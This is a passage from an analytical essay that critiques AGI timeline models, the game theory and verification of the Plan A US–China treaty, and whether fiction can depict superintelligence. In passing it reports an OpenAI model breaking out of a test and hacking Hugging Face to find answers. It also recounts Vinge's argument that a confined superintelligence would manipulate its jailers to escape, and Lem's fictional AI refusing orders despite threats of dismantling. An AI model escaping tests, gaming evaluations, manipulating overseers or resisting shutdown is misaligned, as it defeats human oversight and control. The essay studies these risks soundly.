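Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also offer a model simple enough to work out by hand. It forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and the model has uplift minus one growing exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

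log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2, the top of the range METR measured | May 2029 |

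The current uplift matters most of these, and people can measure it today. METR thinks its own figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to join its study. A better study could therefore narrow the forecast more than further debate about the required uplift.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The timelines model that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027* in 2025 relied on a different measure, the length of tasks that AIs can complete. METR times people on a task and then checks whether AIs can do it. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people an hour. In early 2025, the best AI's horizon was 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three and a half months in 2024–25.

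Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic extended this trend to forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that could replace a company's coders even if each coder were as good as the company's best, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. Lifland thought such an AI would need a horizon of ten years, and Jurkovic thought it would need a month and a half. They added a few months for the AI to become cheap, shortened the wait to allow for AI's help with research, and ran the calculation many times, drawing inputs at random from ranges they had chosen.

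They gave a probability of about 40% to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. As with Forethought's robots, doublings that keep getting shorter add up to a limited time. If the first takes six months, the total is a geometric series:

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

| Doublings | Horizon multiplied by | Months at a constant six | Months if each takes 10% less |
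|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 30 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 | 39 |
| 20 | 1 million | 120 | 53 |
| 50 | 1,000 trillion | 300 | 59.7 |

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months, whatever its starting length. The date depends only on how long the first doubling takes and the percentage by which each later doubling time shrinks. Lifland and Jurkovic's first doubling took 4.5 months, so the horizon would become infinite after 45 months. If each doubling time shrank by 5% instead of 10%, it would take 90 months, and at 15% it would take 30.

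### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal objected that the starting point barely changes the curve's forecast. If AI doesn't help with the research and a year is 2,000 working hours, going from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting 60 billion times lower, at 15 nanoseconds, takes 52 doublings but only 45 months, so the much weaker AI would become a superhuman coder just eight months later.

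A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the published code. The most likely date stayed in mid-2026, but the median moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2035. The whole forecast was therefore more sensitive to the starting value than the curve was, presumably because the runs with a constant doubling time needed many more years. As titotal acknowledges, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a while. It would then need support from theory or past data.

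The curve had little theoretical support. One argument for it was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. The faster growth since 2024 might have been a one-off gain from training AIs to act as agents. Lifland and Jurkovic also suggested that moving from week-long to year-long tasks takes about half as much new skill as moving from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal doubts this, because an amateur can get through a week-long job with tutorials and copied code, but a year-long job takes someone with years of experience.

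The only argument for an infinite horizon was that a superhuman AI should be able to handle tasks of any length. The 2025 write-up presented this argument as uncertain, but by December the AI Futures Project had accepted it. Even if it is right, it implies only that the horizon becomes infinite at some point. The date comes from the 10% figure, which the original model held constant with little justification.

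The curve also fitted past data poorly. When titotal ran the model backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up progress on algorithms by 3–30%. METR had only 11 data points, too few to settle the shape of the trend. titotal fitted two curves to them almost equally well, one giving an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With METR's own constant doubling time, the horizon reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035.

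Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second method, which started from the date when AIs would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen, not the curve. titotal also found that a graph Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared on social media as *AI 2027*'s prediction did not come from the model, so readers who compared new AIs with that graph were not testing the forecast.

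### What Lifland changed

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo within hours. He offered titotal a $500 bounty, promised to correct the graph and the write-up, and conceded that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. He defended adjusting inputs by judgement, and including important factors even when nobody has good data on them. He also maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Their probability of arriving by the end of 2027 was over 10% in his updated model, even without the superexponential curve.

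He had not looked closely at titotal's criticism of how the model handled AI's help with research, and thought that part seemed reasonable. It turned out to contain the most costly mistakes. The December 2025 model moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, comparing median settings with superexponential growth in both versions. The AI Futures Project attributes the five years to these changes:

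| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly about the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need chips as well as researchers | 1 year |

The old model left out diminishing returns, so if AIs doubled research effort, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. So titotal was right to distrust the research speed-up, but the forecast moved by years without any change to the curve that drew the most criticism.

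### Is a flawed model better than none?

Lifland called the 2025 model the "least bad" available and argued that publishing it let others see his reasoning and improve on it. In the comments on titotal's post, Ben West asked which better model people should use to make decisions. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thezvi objected that titotal was holding an AI forecast to the standards of physics.

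Another commenter replied that some models are worse than none, and gave the example of the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. Gregory Lewis suggested using many different models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving this one very little weight. titotal recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland mostly agreed, but pointed out that such plans are hard to choose without a rough idea of how likely each outcome is.

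The model was useful to its authors, who could find the missing diminishing returns only because they had written their assumptions down. Its value to other people depends on how much they trusted the date. People who would otherwise have ignored AGI may have learned that it could come soon, but anyone who planned their life around 2027 because of a simulation was relying on a 10% figure that nobody had measured.

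### Where the forecasts stand now

The forecasts soon moved back to earlier dates. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was around the end of 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it in mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. By then, Lifland's median had moved from mid-2032 to January 2030.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put AI's contribution at a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace all of a company's human researchers, in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

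This makes the 2025 model's dates look much better than they did a year ago. It also suggests that the December correction went too far, because the AI Futures Project had reduced the research speed-up that METR's evidence concerns. But METR's evidence doesn't support the time-horizon curve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares *AI 2027* with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the story's AIs handle tasks over 110 times as long as the real ones, a gap of nearly seven doublings. The comparison isn't exact, because real work is messier than METR's test tasks. If both findings hold, though, AI is speeding up research without the long task horizons that the 2025 model required first.

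Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but sees no evidence in METR's report that superhuman AI researchers would soon become superhuman at everything else. Mastering other fields could require data from those fields, which may be slow to collect. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much a related assumption matters, using a variant of the AI Futures Project's model in which AIs learn to judge whether a measured improvement has real value. In this variant, AI matches top experts in June 2027 if that skill improves as fast as the AIs' other research skills, but in February 2029 if it improves a sixth as fast.

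### Testing a story or fitting it

A model tests a story only if some result would make the author change it. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* and its supporting research side by side, and chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median when work began. By publication his median was 2028, but the team kept 2027, which was still his most likely year, partly because changing it would have been annoying, as Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*. The team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 implausible, but the model was unlikely to do that because its input ranges were so wide and it put so much weight on a curve that reaches infinity before 2030.

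Authors can also fit a model to their expectations without meaning to. In August 2026, Kokotajlo took some confidence from the fact that three ways of setting the model's threshold for an Automated Coder gave nearly the same date, but he had guessed the inputs to all three. A note to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, although Lifland did look at the simpler uplift model's results first.

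The November test of the AI Futures Model was harder, because its forecasts were already public. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up as large as the one METR's report implied had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is a reasonable way to update a forecast, but because the simulations were selected to match METR's figure, the match is no longer evidence for the model. Those simulations were also very unlikely under the original forecast, so they may match for the wrong reasons.

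*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that people independent of the AI companies challenge the core assumptions of influential models and compare the models' predictions with what happens.

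## Would governments and companies keep to the roles the story gives them?

Most post-AGI scenarios depend on governments keeping promises, or on companies and voters behaving in a certain way for years. An author can take a country's chip supply from a model, but that figure doesn't show whether its government will keep a promise about how to use the chips. An actor defects when it breaks an agreement or leaves its assigned role because it gains by doing so. To check a scenario for defection, a reader can list the actors, what else each could do, and what each would gain.

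The companies in Citrini's memo behave plausibly. A company that kept its office staff to protect consumer spending would pay all their wages, but most of what they spent would go to other companies. So each company lays people off, even though all of them might do better if none did. The government's behavior is harder to believe, because a president facing 10% unemployment has a lot to gain from sending people money.

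Plan A asks more of its actors:

| Actor | Role in the plan | Tempting alternative | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Slow down and let others catch up | Train a banned AI in secret | A permanent lead |
| Chinese government | Declare its chips and admit inspectors | Hide chips, or sign and cheat | Overtaking the United States |
| Leading AI companies | Publish their research | Hide their best methods, or lobby against the deal | Profit and power |
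| Canada and Mongolia | Host a foreign power's data centres | Refuse | Not becoming a target |
| Other countries | Follow the rules for a share of the benefits | Join one side in a secret project | A share of its lead |

In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a site about law and security, Kokotajlo put America's lead over China at about six months. The United States and its companies would therefore give up the most by slowing down, and the AI Futures Project expects the leading companies to oppose the plan. They may accept something milder. Kokotajlo was encouraged when about 1,000 employees of AI companies petitioned for governments to be able to slow development, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the idea.

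### When does a breach pay?

A breach pays if the gain before detection exceeds the chance of punishment times its cost:

G > p × C

Suppose a secret AI project is worth $10 billion to a country for every month it goes undetected, and inspectors need six months to find it. The gain, G, is $60 billion. If the chance of punishment, p, is 80% and the cost of punishment, C, is $100 billion, the expected punishment is $80 billion and cheating doesn't pay. If AI progress then becomes twice as fast, so that each month of cheating is worth $20 billion, the gain rises to $120 billion. Cheating now pays unless inspectors can find the project within four months or C rises above $150 billion. A treaty that works when governments sign it can therefore fail a few years later under the same terms.

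The condition changes if a breach could win permanent dominance, because nobody can punish the winner. If w is the chance of winning and V is what winning is worth, and we ignore any smaller gains, a breach pays if

w × V > (1 − w) × p × C

If the prize is worth $100 trillion, a little less than the world now produces in a year, even a 1% chance of winning is worth $1 trillion, while the expected punishment is still only about $79 billion. Deterring the breach would take a penalty of about $1.3 trillion. A government that fears its rival is cheating is even harder to deter, because it also has to count what it would lose if the rival won.

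On the other hand, winning is worth much less if the winner cannot control what it has built. Suppose a rushed superintelligence has a 50% chance of escaping control, and a government considers that outcome as bad as dominance is good. The prize is then worth nothing on average. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under race conditions. A government that agreed with him would have little reason to cheat, so the plan has to deter leaders who disagree with him.

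### How Plan A tries to make cheating pointless

In the inspection system that Alexander describes on Astral Codex Ten, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. This is feasible because only a few companies design advanced AI chips, only a few factories make them, and most existing chips are in large buildings that are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

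Someone could still train a dangerous AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss. The AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than ten years, so the deal can work even if inspectors miss some chips, but only for a limited time. Alexander adds that arms treaties tend not to last. New START, between Russia and the United States, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. For both reasons, he wants the plan to achieve its aims within a decade or two.

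The inspectors would not need to read customers' conversations with chatbots, which could stay as private as they are today. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that slow connections between chips make a data centre very inefficient for training new models but leave it usable for serving customers. Companies would have to publish everything they did in the data centres built for research.

Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also thinks governments could verify several kinds of AI agreement, and that research now would make this cheaper and safer. He is much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas, such as weapons. This matters for Plan A, which has to limit robots as well as data centres. Plan A would confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor, but it would be harder to persuade an army to let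 a rival inspect its drones.

Open research reduces the gain from cheating in another way. If every company must publish its methods, a discovery no longer gives its owner much of a lead, and companies in other countries can catch up. This rule, which the plan calls *total research transparency*, should also make it easier to notice a company that trains its AI to favour its owners' politics. But it helps anyone who later breaks the deal, because they start with everybody's best ideas.

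### Destroying the chips

Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD) is Plan A's fallback if the deal collapses. Under Plan A, countries build far more chips than exist today, so a race after a collapse would be much faster than the one the deal had stopped. The United States and China therefore each get the means to destroy the other's new data centres. The chips contain remote kill switches. In case someone disables them, the Americans put their data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and the Chinese put theirs in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. If the deal broke down, Kokotajlo expects the owners to destroy their own chips before an enemy could seize them. Both countries would then have roughly the computing power they had at the start.

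thezvi calls MACD a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an idea from 2025 that needs no treaty. Under MAIM, any state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by quietly corrupting a training run or, in the extreme, by bombing a data centre. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* separates two claims in the idea. One is that states will do this anyway. The other is that governments should prepare to do it well, because a race that nobody is allowed to win would be slower and leave more time for safety research.

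MAIM depends on states being able to see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. A state with too little information may act too late, or it may misread a harmless project and start a war. Plan A's inspections and open research would supply much of the missing information. Kokotajlo also thinks kill switches are less likely than missiles to lead to a world war. But under Plan A both countries must deliberately make themselves vulnerable, which no government has to do under MAIM.

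### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson's objection, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that the plan makes defection more tempting every year. By the start of 2033, the world has about 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. Davidson takes from the AI Futures Project an estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess, three times faster. If the explosion would have taken a year at the start of the deal, these figures give:

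| Year the deal breaks | Computing power | Length if each tenfold rise gives 5× speed | Length if it gives 3× speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100× | 15 days | 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 14 hours | 4–5 days |

If inspectors needed a week to be sure of a breach in 2033, the cheater would by then have finished half of its intelligence explosion under one estimate but only a sixth under the other, so the choice of estimate would matter a great deal. By 2040 it would hardly matter, because the explosion would be over within the week under either estimate. The 2040 figures are probably too short, since some experiments take a week however many chips are available. But even a month-long explosion would be over before inspectors who needed two months found it.

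Algorithms add to the danger from chips. Companies publish their new algorithms, and an international body called the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country or company that cheated could start using all the banned ones at once. The number of countries and companies able to attempt this also grows, so each government has more rivals to fear.

Davidson doubts that MACD can stop a cheater. Detection might take days, while the treaty only works if it takes hours, and it would be harder still if the cheater had millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. The cheater could also copy its AI elsewhere before losing the data centres, or fly in troops to defend them. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within China's reach and others within America's. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy part of Europe's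 computing power, and could do little if China and Europe were cheating together.

Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from firing would, under MACD, stop each side from punishing a cheat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. To prevent a quick rebuild, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on them. The lobbying against destroying an economy would be far stronger.

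The threat also favors the United States. In 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some older chips in storage, beyond the reach of MACD, and the United States has 80% of that stored computing power to China's 8%. If both sides carried out their threats, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. On these numbers, punishing a breach would improve America's relative position and worsen China's, so China has the weaker reason to punish, even though it is the one that has to deter the current leader.

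Kokotajlo accepts that dry tinder is a problem, and the AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones. Kokotajlo thinks the plan could work without MACD, at greater risk, and describes the kill switches as a last resort for when one side truly fears that the other will build superintelligence and attack. This partly answers Davidson, because a Chinese government could have that fear without believing that AIs might escape human control, which makes the threat more credible than he allows. Destroying the new chips would also buy time. On his figures, an explosion that was halfway through its 15 days in 2033 would need another six months on the old chips. It is less clear whether six months would help China, with a tenth of America's computing power.

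Davidson suggests two changes. One is to have highly reliable AIs destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a breach, so that nobody is tempted to hesitate. The other is to limit chips instead of algorithms, and let AI improve slowly through better software. That would leave much less computing power available for a sudden advance, but better software leaks easily to secret projects, and more computing power probably allows safer designs, such as large models that reason in text people can read. He isn't sure which approach is safer. He prefers to start by limiting chips, because a government can build more data centres later but would find it very hard to give up the ones it had.

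How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without the plan. If an uncontrolled explosion is coming anyway and would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster does little extra harm. If a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%, the plan could create the danger it was meant to avoid. Davidson is sympathetic to the plan and thinks it reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

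### Would anyone sign?

Another criticism is that Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring the other side and for destroying its computers, but hardly any for settling a dispute before it reaches that point. If China considers an American training method unsafe and the United States disagrees, governments in the story bargain until those with the most influence get their way. Treaties normally limit such contests by setting a procedure for resolving them. Writing one would be difficult, because neither country would want to be outvoted or to let a third country cast the deciding vote.

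One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but thinks that openness plus MACD improves on the present even without a better design. *Total research transparency would be nice* similarly treats openness as the main way the regime decides what to regulate. But openness helps only when the parties disagree about facts. If they agree on what a company did but disagree about how much risk to take, publishing more of its research will not settle the disagreement.

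The critic also doubts that China would feel it needed a deal. China leads the United States in electricity, batteries and robots, and may not believe that it will lose its independence by being several months behind in AI. The author conceded that the argument for Chinese participation is weaker if China catches up or fails to see the danger, but added that the United States would then have more reason to sign. That is fair, but both countries must want a deal at the same time.

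Signing would also replace a vague risk with a definite one, because either government could then cripple the other's economy for reasons unrelated to AI. China might do so if it came to depend on chips less than America did, and an unstable president might do so for no good reason. The warning signs would also be less clear than those of a nuclear attack. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other has radar, but the only evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a disputed judgement by experts.

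Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a related objection to the data centres in Mongolia and Canada. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because some of each side's missiles would survive a first strike, so neither side has to fire early. Data centres close to a rival's territory would not survive, and a false alarm could lead one side to seize or destroy them before the other acted. Kokotajlo's remarks to Lawfare suggest the reply that data centres will be targets in a crisis anyway, and that it is better to lose them without a war. That may be right about how a crisis ends, but it does little to prevent one. Friedman's point also counts against Davidson's automatic system, which would destroy most of two economies if it misread a sensor fault.

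Friedman also complains that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient places on a map rather than countries with their own governments. thezvi quotes a reader who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they are put there because America could easily destroy them. thezvi doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan if Canada is paid enough.

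Kokotajlo has become slightly more hopeful that governments will adopt the plan. The interviewer at Lawfare noted that he had raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered that of an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%. The change followed an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. Kokotajlo also regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. According to Rodriguez and Cox, one of his reasons is that Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances, so slowing America also slows China. Starting this way would make the opening of the story easier to believe, because the United States could take the first step without having to trust China.

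### Leaders who ignore their interests

All these calculations treat a country as one person with one goal. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that politicians "follow a different rationality". The reader wrote that China is America's most important foreign policy problem, yet the United States had recently gone to war with Iran and intervened in Venezuela. Nvidia's success in influencing export controls is another example, because a company with a lot at stake may affect a decision more than the national interest does.

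When a government or company in a scenario acts against its incentives, the author has to explain why. Readers can assess a claim like "The president ignores the treaty because a chip company paid for the campaign." Unexpected cooperation also needs an explanation. Kokotajlo reminded Rodriguez that the United States and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to allies in the Second World War, coordinating constantly even while the Soviets spied on the atomic bomb project. They had a common enemy that was already attacking. For Plan A to work, the leaders of both governments must believe that the danger from AI is about as urgent as that attack was.

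An author can also ask other people to play the actors, because a player who is trying to win will look for moves that the author doesn't want to find. Kokotajlo would like policymakers to test their plans in war games, and cites the Battle of Midway as a warning. In a Japanese rehearsal, the officer playing the Americans had his fleet lie in wait to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because the Americans were not supposed to know that the Japanese were coming. In the actual battle, the Americans did know, and did much the same thing.

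### Would a good outcome last without a treaty?

In some scenarios, societies compete without a treaty. Alexander gives an example of how quickly this could matter. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and America could easily crush China. Plan A therefore limits growth as well as AI.

A society could also fall behind by looking after its people. In the economy of robots and steel described earlier, setting aside a fifth of output for people cuts yearly growth from 100% to 60%. After ten years, that economy is again about a ninth the size of one that sets nothing aside. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks more generally whether goodness can compete.

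A decent society might be able to compete with ruthless ones. If it is patient, it could reinvest nearly everything now and enjoy the results later, so its values would slow its growth very little. It could also survive with a small share of the world's wealth if defending territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. But patience doesn't help if winning requires things that good people refuse to do, such as attacking neighbours or handing all decisions to AIs. A scenario in which decent societies flourish beside ruthless ones should therefore explain what protects them. Carlsmith raised the question of whether they can compete at a Vancouver workshop in July 2025, "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria: Are There Any Good Ones?", and the participants did not agree on an answer.

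People could also lose influence without any ruthless rival. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this possibility gradual disempowerment in 2025. Governments now depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies depend on them as workers and customers, so both have a reason to treat people reasonably well. If AIs took people's place, that reason would weaken, and people might lose their influence even if every actor kept to its role and nobody broke a law or an agreement. Looking for defection would therefore not reveal the problem.

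Many governments that live on oil revenue need little from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that existing institutions can outlast the government's economic dependence on its citizens that helped create them, at least for several decades and while voters can still strike or fight. Plan A's citizens have a dividend, a vote and published AI research. An author who wants these to last needs to explain why a government that no longer needed its voters would continue to count their votes.

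AGI itself might explain why governments and companies in a scenario keep to their roles. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that it could make institutions stable for millions of years. Human institutions change partly because leaders die and their successors want different things. AIs could preserve an exact record of an institution's goals, keep many copies of themselves, and check one another for drift from those goals. This would protect a tyranny just as well as a democracy. The institution would still need enough power to resist outsiders, so such lock-in is most plausible after most of the world's powers have agreed to it or one of them has defeated the others.

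Plan A eventually relies on something like this. As Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten, around 2040 governments give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to decide ordinary policy. If a leader attempted a coup, the AIs would refuse to help. Most human temptations to defect would then matter much less, but a mistake about the AIs' values would be very hard to undo. Alexander wants the handover to wait until people are very certain that the AIs are aligned. If that took 20 years instead of 10, the treaty would have to last well beyond the point when a project on hidden chips might succeed.

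## Can an author depict a mind smarter than the author?

In 1966 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. He once tried something similar, and the editor John W. Campbell sent back a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The online article *Vinge law* reprints Vinge's account. He concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

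Vinge (1993) later wrote, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that he expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that authors who tried to imagine what came next met "an opaque wall across the future". He explains why in an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*. Mark Twain, brought here by time machine, would understand our world within a day or two, he says, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. If a world with superhuman intelligence would be as far beyond us as ours is beyond a goldfish, the last chapters of *AI 2027* describe something their authors could not have understood.

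### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

If you could predict every move the chess computer Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. So if Deep Blue plays better than you, you can't predict all its moves. Likewise, an author who knew exactly what a superintelligence would do in every situation would be as capable as the superintelligence.

The argument is valid, but it proves much less than Vinge's wall. An author may still predict some of the moves. The argument also applies only when the author has no more time or information than the character, which is rarely true in fiction. It doesn't apply to a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play, and it doesn't settle whether anyone can predict how the game will end.

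Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the dangers of superintelligence, thinks we can often predict what a smarter agent will achieve without predicting how. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well and knows the roads. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety, calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. As an agent gets smarter, we become more sure of the outcome even as we become less sure of the actions that lead to it.

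The entry separates the two kinds of prediction with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which is best, so you give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and your chances are worse than you believed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

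Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected, fairly, to treating predictable outcomes as a sign of intelligence. One wrote that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, yet nobody considers gravity intelligent. Another pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can say when the heating will come on. But a third reader noticed a difference that matters to authors. You can work out where the pinball ends up from just the odds of each bounce, but to work out who wins a game against the chess champion Garry Kasparov, you have to know that he is trying to win.

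So an author who has established what a superintelligence wants can reasonably claim that it will succeed. The method is a guess, and a story that describes it in detail is less likely to be right than one that gives only the result. Steps that would serve almost any goal are a partial exception. In Arbital's example, we might recognise that the pipes of a huge alien machine carry fluid and its cables carry power without knowing what the machine was for. An author can therefore have a superintelligence acquire energy and computing power even if its final aims are unclear.

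Knowing an AI's goal is not enough to predict the outcome if skill doesn't decide it. The research group AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks the ball bounces off. Even if a superintelligence could measure the ball's position a thousand times more precisely, it could predict only about four more bounces. A plot in which an AI foresees a chain of accidents years ahead is therefore hard to believe. But a good player with flippers can keep the ball in play without such a forecast, by reacting to each bounce, so a plot in which the AI keeps correcting its course is much more plausible.

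*Playing in the dark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some conflicts are about legitimacy and obligation, and have no solution that a clever enough person could find. Its example is the "Whiz Kids", brilliant young analysts whom US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara brought into the Pentagon in the 1960s. They reasoned carefully about Vietnam, and the result was a catastrophe. The Whiz Kids were only somewhat cleverer than other officials, so their failure is weak evidence about superintelligence. Still, an author who has an AI settle a civil war should explain why the two sides accept the settlement.

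### A billion experts as a minimum

Epoch AI has a way to reason about what superintelligence could do without predicting any of its moves. If a billion AIs, each matching the top human experts at almost every cognitive task, could develop molecular nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs should manage it too, because they could at least do whatever the expert-level AIs would have done. People already argue this way when they estimate that AI no better than humans could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year.

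This gives a lower bound, so a negative answer settles little. If the billion experts would fail, smarter AIs might still succeed, but the author then has to explain what the smarter ones can do that the experts can't. (How long a particular technology would take the experts is a separate estimate, of the kind needed for a Dyson sphere.)

The bound may also be very loose. Vinge calls a mind that is only faster than ours "weakly superhuman", and doubts that speed can replace depth. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. Likewise, a billion human-level experts might never think of something obvious to a deeper mind. Vinge complains that most speculation about superintelligence relies on the weak kind.

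But Vinge relies on it too, when he argues that nobody could safely keep a superintelligence locked up. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would have about 19,000 years, for each of their weeks, to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. If a fast human mind could escape, a deeper one presumably could as well. A loose lower bound doesn't weaken an argument like this, because the minimum is already enough to escape.

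The lower-bound argument doesn't establish what a greater mind would choose to do. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem illustrates this in "Golem XIV", a story in his *Imaginary Magnitude*, in which the Pentagon spends $276 billion on computers to plan its wars. An early model, Golem VI, defeats an imaginary enemy led by the best graduates of West Point, so the much more intelligent Golem XIV could surely do the same. Instead it turns to philosophy. It tells the generals that it has no interest in their doctrine or in America's position in the world, and doesn't change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it. Its successor, Honest Annie, stops answering altogether.

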